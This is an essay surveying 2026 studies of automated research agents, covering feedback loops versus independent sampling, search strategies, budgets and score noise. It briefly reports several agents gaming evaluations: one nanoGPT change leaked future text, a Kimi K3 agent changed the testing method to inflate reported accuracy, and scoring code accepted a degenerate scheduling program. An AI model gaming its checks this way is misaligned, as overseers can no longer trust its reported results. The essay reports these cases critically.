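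The agent worked on two tasks. One was to improve nanoGPT, a small program for training language models, so that it would train a 124-million-parameter model to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes. The other was to improve GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, used here to teach a small model to solve mathematics problems. The agent could propose anything from a new learning rate to a new algorithm. During development, some of its changes to nanoGPT gave the model access to future text, so the researchers changed the evaluation to prevent this.

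The search runs in rounds of 80 ideas for nanoGPT and 50 for GRPO:

1. In the first round, the model proposes every idea without seeing any results.
2. In later rounds, it writes part of the batch by exploiting earlier successes. It reads ideas that beat the starting code and proposes variants that combine their strengths.
3. It writes the rest by exploring. It reads a random sample of earlier ideas, as many as fit in the prompt, and proposes something completely different.
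4. The executor tests the whole batch and adds the results to the record.

The split between exploiting and exploring starts out even and gradually shifts towards exploiting.

To measure the effect of feedback, Si and colleagues ran GPT-5 on nanoGPT and compared the first three rounds of the search with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The search did clearly better as soon as it could use earlier results. This appears to be the same experiment cited from *Continually self-improving AI* in the first section, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

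The search used longer prompts than the independent attempts, but this probably matters little. Each nanoGPT trial occupies eight graphics processors for 25 minutes, so the experiments should use far more compute than processing the text. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covers only one model on one task, and Si and colleagues report no repeated searches.

Over ten rounds, the best ideas from any of three models improved greatly on the starting code:

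| Task | Starting code | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: accuracy on validation problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT: minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human GRPO result comes from students in a Stanford course, and the human nanoGPT result comes from a public leaderboard where experts compete for the fastest time. Independent ideas also improved on the starting code, so the improvement over that code doesn't measure how much feedback helped. On GRPO, the starting code scored 48.0%, and the best of 50 independent ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4%. The search with the same model reached 69.4% within its first 150 ideas, so the best independent idea achieved more than half of the search's gain.

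Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped finding much better ideas after the first few rounds, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving. The best-of-N comparison used GPT-5 and stopped after three rounds, so it doesn't show whether the search would have stayed ahead with more rounds.

The search did more than adjust settings. A language model sorted the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code, which Si and colleagues call algorithmic:

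| Model | GRPO: tuning | GRPO: algorithmic | nanoGPT: tuning | nanoGPT: algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5% | 95% | 15% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 59% | 31% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 96% | 9% | 91% |

On nanoGPT, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas were worse on average than its tuning ideas, but its best idea was algorithmic. The 69.4% result on GRPO, though, came from tuning. Sonnet found early that a simpler training objective worked better than the standard one, then adjusted the settings around it.

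As another way of learning from results, Si and colleagues trained the model that proposes the ideas. They used reinforcement learning to reward an open model, Qwen3-30B, for ideas that scored well. On GRPO, the average score of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training, with failed ideas counted as zero. The best score in each round showed no clear upward trend.

The model had learned to favour simple, safe ideas. At the start of training on nanoGPT, 51 of its 128 ideas involved either swapping one normalisation method for another or averaging weights over the course of a training run. That rose to 119 of 128 by round 68. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often, so the training also favoured shorter reasoning. A higher average is of little use for discovery if the best idea doesn't improve. Adding a reward for variety brought no clear gain in early rounds.

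### Taking away the record of earlier trials

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could build on the best code so far but couldn't see how anyone had reached it. Their main test used Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes together with its code. Training and evaluation may each take up to ten minutes on eight graphics processors.

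In the full system, ten agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 work in parallel, each on a speciality such as the model's architecture or its optimizer. They share a lineage that records hypotheses, code changes, scores and failures. Ning and colleagues compared this with three other versions, each with 200 trials and the same starting code. A "valid improvement" is a trial that beats the previous best score without breaking the rules.

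| Version | Reduction in loss | Valid improvements | Change from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73% | 16 | None |
| Ten generic agents | 0.60% | 10 | No specialities |
| One generalist | 0.52% | 14 | No specialities, and one agent instead of ten |
| No lineage | 0.33% | 3 | No record of earlier trials |

The version without lineage is the cleanest comparison because it changes only one thing. Its last improvement came at trial 75, and the next 125 trials produced none.

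These agents still started from the current best code and knew its score, so their attempts weren't independent, and improvements could build up as in greedy hill-climbing. They lost access to the leaderboard, the summaries of past ideas, the recent results and the tools for reading old code. The experiment therefore measures what a record of past trials adds to hill-climbing. A true best-of-N control would also have lost the improved code, and might have done worse still.

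Part of the problem was the ten-minute limit on evaluation. The best code already used nearly all of that time, so adding a new idea often pushed it over the limit. This happened in 61.5% of trials without lineage and 19.0% with it. A one-sentence warning in the prompt that there was almost no time to spare might have recovered some of the difference.

But the time limit doesn't fully explain the difference. The ten generic agents, which did have lineage, exceeded it in 59.0% of their trials and still found ten improvements. Variety doesn't explain the difference either. Ning and colleagues grouped proposals with similar wording and calculated the effective number of groups, which was 135 for the full system, 122 without lineage and only 41 for the generic agents. The agents without lineage proposed many different ideas but couldn't tell which directions earlier trials had ruled out.

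The other two rows are harder to interpret. The generalist had the most complete feedback because it could read every earlier result before its next trial, whereas parallel agents can't see the results of trials still in progress. It finished behind the ten specialists partly because it spent 32 trials on variations of one edit that failed before training began. At 2.26 trials an hour, it also takes about 88 hours to run 200 trials, compared with 11 hours for the specialists.

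Ning and colleagues ran each version once, so the difference between 0.60% and 0.52% could easily be luck. The difference between 16 improvements and three is more convincing, but a second run of each version would have helped.

They also ran the full system on two other tasks, without controls. One run shows how a result can suggest the next experiment. The task was to get the best score from a language model trained for up to 90 minutes, starting from a score of 0.162. An agent switched some of the model's layers to a faster implementation. This raised the score only to 0.170 but left a lot of time unused. Later agents read this in the lineage and used the time to train on more text, which raised the score to 0.203 and eventually to 0.224. An independent attempt would have had to make the model faster and also guess how much extra training this would allow.

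### Independent sampling for $20

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler methods. The first is independent sampling, another name for best-of-N. The second, sequential sampling, uses a little feedback. It generates 20 programs, and then each time it asks the model for a new one, it shows the model three that ran successfully, picked at random regardless of score, along with their scores. After ten rounds it starts again from scratch.

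The mathematics comparison used nine problems on which AlphaEvolve had been tested, such as packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. That paid for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve trials, while independent sampling could use up to 2,000 programs. One of ShinkaEvolve's developers helped with its runs, and the researchers adjusted some of its settings because the defaults weren't competitive.

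Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. This is a poor result for ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery but not evidence against feedback, which sequential sampling also uses. The results look different when both methods are compared with independent sampling, as in the table. It counts problems from the published scores and includes the study's ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, where the established system was AIDE.

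| Method with feedback | Problems | Better than independent sampling | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 9 mathematical bounds | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Sequential sampling | 9 mathematical bounds | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AIDE | 10 Kaggle competitions | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Sequential sampling | 10 Kaggle competitions | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Methods with feedback were ahead more often than behind in every row, and their lead was largest on Kaggle, where every method had 24 hours on one graphics processor. New programs almost never ran the first time, so Gideoni and colleagues let both simple methods debug each program until it worked. Independent sampling on Kaggle therefore included code repair, but it produced each solution without knowledge of the others.

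Independent sampling did better at designing heuristics, which are quick ways to find good but not necessarily perfect solutions to hard optimisation problems. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve wastes some of a small budget on partial edits, or that its strictly sequential search follows poor early directions. Fifty trials may be too few for a loop to catch up, as in the worked model in the previous section.

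The last task was to design agent scaffolds for solving problems from a mathematics competition. The scores were too noisy to guide any search. Each method tested at least about 50 scaffolds on the same 30 questions, three times each, and picked the highest scorer. Every winner's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on the next year's questions. A simple majority vote, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used, did better than all of them and lost only about five points. When the researchers tested the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, a scaffold chosen by ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating one chosen by independent sampling.

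Gideoni and colleagues also found that the prompt could matter as much as the method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote them to prevent its particular mistakes. If each system gets its own prompt, differences in results may reflect the hints rather than the methods. The main experiments avoided this by giving every method the same minimal prompt.

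How a person sets up the problem can matter more than whether agents learn from results. In one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the goal was to make a bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods, with or without feedback, reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

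### The same test repeated on quantum codes

*Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (Baek, Won and Kim, 2026) repeated its comparison more often than the other three studies did. The task was to write a program that searches for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect quantum information from noise. Each program gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher if it finds the required codes more often and sooner.

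In each run, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote seven programs with feedback and seven without. For the independent programs, the model always saw the same starting program and its results. For the iterative ones, it saw the best program so far and the latest attempt, with their scores. The researchers then chose one program from each group and tested both with new random seeds.

They did this ten times under each of four conditions, which differed in the advice that both sides received:

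| Advice to the model | Average score, independent | Average score, iterative | Runs with iteration ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.018 | 4 of 10 |
| Represent the codes differently | 0.257 | 0.233 | 4 of 10 |
| Change what the search minimises | 0.016 | 0.015 | 4 of 10 |
| Change the search's moves and restarts | 0.146 | 0.349 | 10 of 10 |

Iteration clearly helped in only one condition, where it beat independent attempts every time. The advantage also held on longer codes that were not used to write or choose the programs. At length 13, the success rate was 62.5% for the iterative programs and 13.4% for the independent ones. At length 15, the rates were 33.4% and 0.9%.

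The advice in that condition was so specific that 69 of the 70 independent programs behaved identically on the training problems, so taking the best of seven was usually no better than taking one. The 70 iterative programs showed 22 distinct behaviours. Most of the winners had added something the advice didn't mention, such as a penalty for codes that protect too little against errors.

Iteration cost 1.31 times as much as independent attempts in this condition, and the researchers didn't test the two at equal cost. But the extra money would have paid for only about two more independent programs, which would almost certainly have behaved like the rest. A stricter control would have asked the model for seven deliberately different programs.

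Earlier comparisons by Baek and colleagues, several of which used broader advice, show how unstable such results can be. In the first, with four runs, the iterative programs succeeded in 38 of 64 tests and the independent ones in 21. When they tested the same programs again with new random seeds, the independent programs did better, succeeding 135 times out of 256, compared with 115 for the iterative ones.

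They then repeated the procedure twice, with eight runs each time. Iteration was ahead in five runs the first time and four the second, and behind in the rest. Its average score was higher both times, by 0.10 and 0.08, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

In the second repetition, the researchers also gave the independent side 12 programs instead of seven, so that both sides used about the same amount of input text. The average score of the chosen independent programs fell slightly, from 0.369 to 0.342, probably because the extra candidates gave the selection step more chances to pick one that had scored well by luck.

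### What counts as the same budget

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens used by a trial in a loop with those used by an independent attempt. The study ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 times each, with 200 trials per run. A trial used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while an independent attempt used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, an evolutionary trial used nearly six times as many tokens as an independent attempt.

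At equal token cost, evolution ranged from slightly behind independent attempts to at most 5% ahead in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it was ahead by 23–28%. That problem asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible.

Oved and colleagues found that evolution's average lead was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens. On the Heilbronn problem, it fell only from about 32% to 26%. These results suggest that how the budget was counted mattered less than the paper implies when it concludes that evolution's advantage is often an artefact of that choice.

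Checking the winning programs made a much bigger difference. One system appeared five times as good as independent sampling at scheduling database transactions, but its best program scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the scoring code accepted this. Removing such programs reduced the lead to 2%.

A lead of a few per cent isn't always small. In circle packing, evolution was ahead by 1–4% at equal token cost, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on the same problem, from 2.634 to 2.63586, was less than 0.1%. The size of the lead also depends on the model, or perhaps the prompt. In Gideoni and colleagues' study, independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2% of ShinkaEvolve on this problem.

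The budget in this comparison also favoured independent sampling. The researchers had 8,000 independent programs per task, which used 28 to 48 million tokens, so they could compare the two methods only up to that budget. By then, doubling the number of independent programs improved the best score by 0% to 3.6%, while the evolutionary runs were still improving. A larger budget would probably have widened evolution's lead.

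A fair comparison should count whichever resource is scarce, which isn't always tokens. Counting tokens makes sense for circle packing, where checking an answer takes little computing, but would be misleading for nanoGPT, where running the experiment uses most of the computing.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies also gave their controls different information:

| Study | What the side without feedback could see | Budget | Searches per condition |
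|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | The starting code | 240 ideas | 1 |
| Ning and colleagues | The best code so far and its score | 200 trials | 1 |
| Gideoni and colleagues, mathematical bounds | The task description | $20 | 1 for ShinkaEvolve |
| Baek and colleagues, main test | The starting program and its results | 7 programs | 10 |
| Oved and colleagues | The task description | 28–48 million tokens | 40 for each evolutionary system |

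But differences between the tasks probably explain more of the disagreement than differences in the controls do. Feedback can add little when one good answer gets close to the best possible score. On the uncertainty inequality, every method reached the same value, and on one of Oved and colleagues' scheduling tasks, all three evolutionary systems tied with independent sampling. Training a language model is different because it has many separate things to improve, and an agent can keep most of its gains as it moves from one to the next. Ning and colleagues' full system was still finding improvements after 700 trials. The Heilbronn problem seems similar, since small changes to a good program kept improving the result.

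The variety of independent attempts matters too. Baek and colleagues' clearest result came from a condition in which independent samples had almost no variety. Si and colleagues' independent ideas could involve any part of the training program, so low variety is less likely to explain their result. It would still help to know how many of those 240 ideas were really different.

These results fit the conditions in the previous section reasonably well. Loops did best where improvements stayed frequent and failures were informative, and worst where the budget was small or the score was noisy. However, the researchers didn't choose their tasks to test those conditions, and explanations are easy to find after seeing the results.

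### How much one run can show

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) uses many runs of the same kinds to study the effect of repetition. Researchers in this field usually run each method once, and sometimes up to three times. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, an evolutionary system called EvoX had the lowest average single-run score of three systems. But it came first when each system was judged by the best of its 40 runs, because its scores varied more from run to run.

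A budget can also be split across several shorter loops, an option between one long loop and many independent attempts. With a budget of 800 trials on a task about scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 trials each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Finding the best split required trying many combinations, and it changed with the budget.

Results varied widely between runs in Baek and colleagues' second repetition. In the first run, the iterative program succeeded in 64 of 64 tests and the independent one in 25. In the seventh, the independent program succeeded in 62 and the iterative one in 44. A researcher who had done only one of these runs could have concluded that feedback was much better than independent attempts, or clearly worse. Even with all eight runs, the researchers estimated that they could reliably detect an average difference only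 if it was at least about 0.38, nearly five times the difference they found.

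## Do elaborate search strategies beat simple ones?

Elaborate search strategies do not consistently beat simple ones. In a controlled comparison of six agents on 18 tasks, greedy hill-climbing did almost exactly as well as a four-stage tree search, and better than evolutionary search or Monte Carlo tree search. However, the ranking depends heavily on a few tasks, and broader search may help where greedy search finds only small gains.

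### Six agents with the same editor

The six agents that Zou and colleagues rebuilt for FML-bench differ mainly in how they choose what to try next. The benchmark's tasks come from ten areas of machine learning, such as privacy, fairness and learning from few labelled images. In each task, the agent starts with published code for a known method and tries to beat that method. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and had three runs of 100 trials on each task. The final results are test scores.

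The tasks use different measures, so Zou and colleagues put them on a common scale:

improvement = (agent's score − baseline score) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

In one task, 20 devices train a shared image classifier without pooling their data. The published method was 45.3% accurate, and the greedy agent reached about 73% on average, an improvement of 27.7 percentage points. A final score below the published method's counts as zero improvement.

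| Agent | Search strategy | Average improvement | Average if only the best of three runs counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | Staged tree search | 0.193 | 0.245 |
| autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best version | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | Separate linear chains | 0.132 | 0.149 |
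| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.180 |

The greedy agent beat the staged tree search on nine tasks, lost on eight and tied on one. At the bottom of the ranking, Monte Carlo tree search did no better on average than the first AI Scientist, even though it learns from every result and the AI Scientist tests each idea without knowing how the others turned out. Feedback isn't enough if the agent uses its trials badly.

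The last column shows that keeping the best of three runs adds about 0.05 to the score of each of the top three agents, while only 0.015 separates first place from third. This comparison favors repetition, because it picks the best run by test score and uses three times as many runs. Even so, running any of these three agents again might improve results more than finding the best one.

### How much of the ranking is luck?

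The top two agents differ by 0.001, far less than the standard error of that difference, which is about 0.017 judging by the spread between rounds. AIDE's deficit is also within the range of chance. The gap of 0.06 between the leaders and the bottom two is too large to explain easily by chance variation between runs.

But a large part of that gap comes from two tasks. In the first, the agent had to stop an attacker from working out which images a model had trained on. The top three agents scored between 0.48 and 0.58, and the other three scored 0.03 or less. In the second, a model had to learn to recognise handwritten digits a few at a time without forgetting the earlier ones. The top two agents averaged 0.35 and 0.38, and no other agent averaged more than 0.16.

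Without those two tasks, all six agents average between 0.143 and 0.165, and OpenEvolve is level with the greedy agent. Dropping the tasks with the biggest gaps will always shrink the differences between agents, and success on those tasks still counts. But a different choice of 18 tasks could easily have changed the order. Scores on the digit task also varied widely between runs. One of the staged tree search's three runs scored 0.727, while the other two averaged 0.16.

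The common scale also means that the overall averages mix rather different quantities, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. For three tasks with no worst possible score, they used the baseline in its place, so an agent that removes 90% of the baseline's error scores 0.9. One of these tasks was to make a language model forget certain training data. Every agent scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on it, and that score made up at least a quarter of each agent's overall average.

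### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues attribute the near-tie to how often edits improve the result, which varies by task. A greedy agent can keep improving when small edits often help, but it gets stuck when most edits fail. Tree search and evolutionary search still have other versions to build on in that case.

To test this, they calculated each task's "opportunity density" from the finished runs:

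density = Σ gₖ / Σ (dₖ / d_max)

Both sums cover only the trials that beat the baseline. gₖ is the gain over the baseline in trial k, dₖ is how far the code had moved from the original by then, and d_max is the furthest it moved in the run. They averaged this over all runs on each task and split the tasks at the median. On the nine dense tasks, the greedy agent came first with 0.349. On the nine sparse tasks, it came fifth of the six with 0.035, and the staged tree search came first with 0.067.

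The formula doesn't measure how often edits help, so this support is weaker than it looks. Both sums cover the same trials, so the number of successes cancels out. If each successful trial gains 0.2 at half the maximum distance, the density is 0.4 whether one trial in a hundred succeeds or ninety do. A "sparse" task is therefore one with small gains for the distance moved, which may mean only that the baseline was already good. One sparse task started at 86.3% accuracy and another at 0.930 on a scale that ends at 1.

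Two tasks also account for almost the whole difference between the greedy agent and the staged tree search on the sparse half. On the other seven, the greedy agent averages 0.035 and the staged tree search 0.036. One of the two tasks is to build a digit classifier that isn't misled by colour, and its results varied widely between rounds. The other, learning useful features from unlabelled images, is more convincing evidence of a difference, because the staged tree search scored about 0.113 in every round while the greedy agent scored almost nothing.

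The greedy agent usually kept improving on sparse tasks. It made its first gain after about 11 trials on average, compared with eight on dense tasks, and found its best version around trial 88. Calling it "stuck" seems too strong, although the later gains may have been small.

### An agent that changes strategy

The natural next step was to build an agent that starts greedily and broadens its search when progress slows. Zou and colleagues' version, AdaptiveSearch, works as follows:

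1. It climbs greedily until its best validation score has risen by no more than 0.025, on the common scale, over the last 50 trials.
2. It then starts up to three branches from its best versions so far and extends them in turn. The first idea on each branch must use a different mechanism, so a change of settings doesn't count.
3. On each branch, it checks how far and in how many directions the code has moved. If progress stalls, it tells the model either to try deeper changes or to return to the direction that last worked.

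AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, higher than any of the six original agents. It scored 0.345 on dense tasks, nearly matching the greedy agent, and 0.071 on sparse tasks, double the greedy agent's score. The density account predicts this pattern.

I'd still treat this idea as promising but unconfirmed. The lead over the staged tree search is 0.015, which is about what chance could produce. Zou and colleagues designed the agent after seeing results on these 18 tasks and then tested it on the same tasks. The third step also uses the furthest that any run's code had moved on each task. That number comes from the 324 earlier runs, so an agent wouldn't have it for a new task. Zou and colleagues also didn't test a version that stayed greedy but received the same instruction to try a different mechanism, so the instruction might account for much of the benefit.

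### Which habits went with success?

Zou and colleagues compared 12 measures of the agents' behaviour with the final improvement in each of the 324 runs, and four had a statistically significant correlation. The strongest, at 0.78, was the average of the best score so far over the whole run, but this is nearly the same measure as the final improvement. Runs that took longer to beat the baseline tended to improve less (−0.29). Moving further from the original code had a weak positive correlation (0.12), and spreading changes over many directions had a weak negative one (−0.14).

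Success did not correlate with the number of distinct kinds of solution (correlation of 0.01) or the number of tokens used. Sakarvadia and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from keeping attempts diverse.

These correlations pool all the tasks, and an easy task gives every agent early and large gains. Within the sparse tasks, the link between an early first gain and final success disappeared. The two weak correlations weren't significant in either half, so they don't show that telling an agent to move further in fewer directions would improve its results.

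### What the shared editor leaves out

To make the comparison fair, Zou and colleagues replaced each agent's code editor with a single model call per edit. They also removed literature searches, checks on plots, and repeated runs with different random seeds. This isolates the search policy well, but it makes the rebuilt agents weaker than the originals, perhaps by different amounts.

The comparison left out the second AI Scientist's plot checks and repeated runs, which might have steered it away from unstable versions. It also left out the full coding agent that normally reads the files and makes the edits in the original autoresearch. It is hard to say which system was weakened more. These omissions matter because AIRA's developers found that a search policy's success depends on the operators paired with it. The near-tie therefore applies to the two search policies when both use the same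 simple editor and model, and the complete systems might rank differently.

### What evolutionary agents do with their trials

Final scores don't show where the effort in an elaborate search goes. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and covered five language models, six mathematics problems and ten competitive programming problems.

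In the median run, about 30% of the lines the agent added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. These lines typically came back about five rounds after they were deleted. Their share of added lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

Some of this growth is unavoidable because deleted lines accumulate over a run, and restoring a line can be the right response to a bad edit. But 30% is high enough to suggest that the agents often lose track of what they have already tried. Showing the model which lines its predecessors deleted would be easy to test.

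Most rounds also contributed nothing to the final program. The median winning program was only six edits away from the starting code on mathematics problems and four on programming problems. So a run of 100 rounds rarely builds a long chain of improvements, although the chance to build one is one of the main arguments for iterating. The other rounds weren't necessarily wasted, because a search has to try some things that fail.

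Pelleriti and colleagues then asked how much of the final result ordinary tuning could have achieved. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematics problems and had a language model identify the adjustable numbers in each. They made 24 attempts to tune these numbers with Bayesian optimisation, an older method that uses the results so far to choose which settings to test next. The tuning improved 22 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse.

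Tuning an intermediate program matched or beat the best result from the whole evolutionary run in 13 of 15 cases. The largest gain was on a version of the Heilbronn problem, where evolution reached 0.521 and tuning reached 0.886.

This is evidence that a language model is an inefficient way to adjust numbers. It isn't evidence against iteration, since Bayesian optimisation also learns from each result. Evolution still had to find the program worth tuning, and tuning the final programs in the same way might have restored their lead. It would be sensible to let the model change the program's structure and use a more efficient method to set the constants.

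The evolutionary agents most often edited programs by adjusting constants and other settings. However, changes to a program's efficiency or overall design were more likely to raise its score, with the odds of an improvement about 1.6 times as high for either kind.

Another experiment shows that breakthroughs depended partly on a good prompt and partly on chance. For 36 cases in which a run reached a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the new programs reached a median of 76% of the original score.

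The scoring data can also make a strategy look better than it is. On one programming problem, OpenEvolve's chosen program gained 1,606 rating points on a hidden test set, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

### Searching over ideas

The strategies so far choose among versions of a program. *AIM* (2026) argues that a research agent should instead manage a pool of ideas written in plain language and decide which ones are worth the cost of testing. If x is an idea, g(x) the program that implements it and v the verifier, then the value of the idea is

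f(x) = v(g(x)).

The aim is to find the idea with the highest value before the budget runs out. This is attractive when an experiment takes hours, because rejecting a poor idea on paper takes very little time. But g is unreliable. If the same prompt can produce programs with very different scores, one low score may reflect the implementation more than the idea. Choosing well also requires the agent to judge ideas before testing them, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang found in their study of human and AI ideas that such judgements were only weakly related to the results.

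### Several agents instead of one

Another way to make a search more elaborate is to divide it among agents. Shen, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research*, compared three arrangements on a version of the autoresearch task:

- A single agent proposed and tested one change at a time.
- Several workers tested separate changes in parallel, and a coordinator tried to merge the ones that helped.
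- A team of three experts edited the same script in turn before each training run. They specialised in architecture, optimisation and efficiency, and an engineer agent repaired crashes.

In one comparison over 50 rounds, the parallel workers found seven improvements and the expert team found three. The workers tended to repeat themselves, shrinking the same part of the network round after round, from four times its reference width to 0.75 times. The experts made more varied changes, and one successful edit altered the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and an embedding size together. They also caused more crashes, because each expert could break something that another had written.

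The parallel workers had an obvious advantage because they trained several versions per round while the team trained one. Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the difference between seven and three may not be reliable. They conclude that expert teams suit complex changes when there is more time, but their evidence is mainly examples of what the team tried, which don't show that it ended up with a better model.

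### The case for orchestration

The most direct opposing argument comes from the developers of the AI Scientist line. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and fall into short-sighted hill-climbing. It proposes an orchestration layer, software that coordinates several coding agents and controls what each one sees.

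In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist but isn't allowed to run anything. A second agent implements and tests the plan. Several workers do this in parallel, each building on its own best version, and they share their conclusions between cycles. After the search ends, other agents run ablations on the winning program and write a paper.

According to the paper's abstract, its ablations suggest that reliable autonomy depends on this layer as well as on the model. The ablations of the search itself, with three runs per setting, support a narrower claim. They use the GRPO task from Si, Yang and colleagues' study, in which an agent improves the training of a small model on mathematics problems.

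The first ablation varied the number of workers. Two workers matched the best score of a single worker in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. The second ablation stopped two workers from seeing each other's conclusions. Workers that shared knowledge improved faster and ended closer together, but their best final score was only slightly higher, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three runs per setting may be too few to detect a moderate benefit. Orchestration did save time, which is valuable when experiments are slow.

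Other results from Lange and colleagues suggest that the model matters more. They ran 70 projects on five tasks, using 14 combinations of a language model and a coding tool such as Codex or Claude Code, and had an AI reviewer score the papers. With the same model, changing the tool made little difference to the scores, and no tool was always best. Changing the model made a bigger difference. On a separate task, retrieving facts from long documents, Claude and GPT models came close to a perfect score, while a DeepSeek model under the same orchestration stayed below 50%. Each model had only one run on this task, but the gap is very large.

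None of these experiments removes the orchestration layer altogether. Comparing coding tools inside the same layer can't show what the layer adds. The missing control is a single coding agent with the same model, task and budget that is simply told to keep improving the score.

The checklists are meant to make results more reliable, which a search score wouldn't measure, but they cover only what someone thought to list. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed how the trained model was tested, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. The checklists didn't reveal this, and the researchers found it only by reading the code.

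### A goal and no research scaffold

*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (Ju, 2026), a case study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, shows how far ordinary coding agents can get without a purpose-built research system. Ju wanted to speed up a program that finds all the points within a given distance of each other, a step in reconstructing particle paths. Ju asked Codex to write a document setting out the goal, the correctness tests and the rules for accepting a change. Codex worked on the program first, then Claude Code took over after reading the document and the log of earlier experiments.

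The agents effectively did greedy hill-climbing with a lineage, guided by measurements of where the program spent its time. Claude Code cut the core search from 360 to 260 milliseconds, but a later check showed that its fastest version got some points near the distance limit wrong. After Codex fixed this, the search took 268 milliseconds. The finished program was 1.58 times as fast as the original, even though its time included moving data to and from the graphics processor and the original's didn't.

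Ju didn't run a specialised research agent on the same problem, so an elaborate search might have done better. The goal document also provided some of the guidance that a scaffold would. It required the agents to profile the program before redesigning it and to keep going after adjusting a few constants. A person set the target of 200 milliseconds to keep Claude Code from settling for an easy gain, and neither agent reached it.

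Ju later started a second Claude Code run from the point where Codex had stopped. It tried a different sequence of ideas and reached 207 milliseconds in about an hour and a half, compared with five and a half hours for the first Claude Code run. However, the new version was exact only when points weren't too densely packed, a condition that the particle data met but the tests hadn't covered. The second run also had no record of what the first had learned, so it repeated an experiment that the first had tried and rejected, having groups of processor threads share each search, and again found that this made the program much slower.

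## Do the gains continue with more time and hold up on fresh data?

Gains can continue with more time and hold up on fresh data, but this depends heavily on how reliable the score is. In 2025, agents that ran for several days tended to peak and then get worse on fresh data, even while the scores they could see kept rising. A newer system with better-protected scores kept improving for three days. Many agents also waste extra time by stopping early or continuing without running experiments.

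### How a search can seem to improve when it doesn't

Suppose an agent tries 100 equally good versions of a program and measures each one with random noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The version with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is, because that is the expected maximum of 100 random draws. On fresh data, it would show no gain on average.

The false progress would also look gradual. The second version has a one-in-two chance of beating the first, the third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Over 100 trials, these chances add up to about 4.2, so a greedy agent would accept about four "improvements" without improving anything.

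Measuring every version four times would halve the noise and cut the winner's false lead to about 1.25 points, but it would take four times as many measurements. *RoboPhD* (2026) shows that extra measurements can be better used to test more candidates. With a budget of 1,500 evaluations, the optimiser GEPA could test about seven candidates on 200 validation examples each, or about 13 on 100 each. The smaller validation set led to better test scores in all eight comparisons, four of which used a version of autoresearch.

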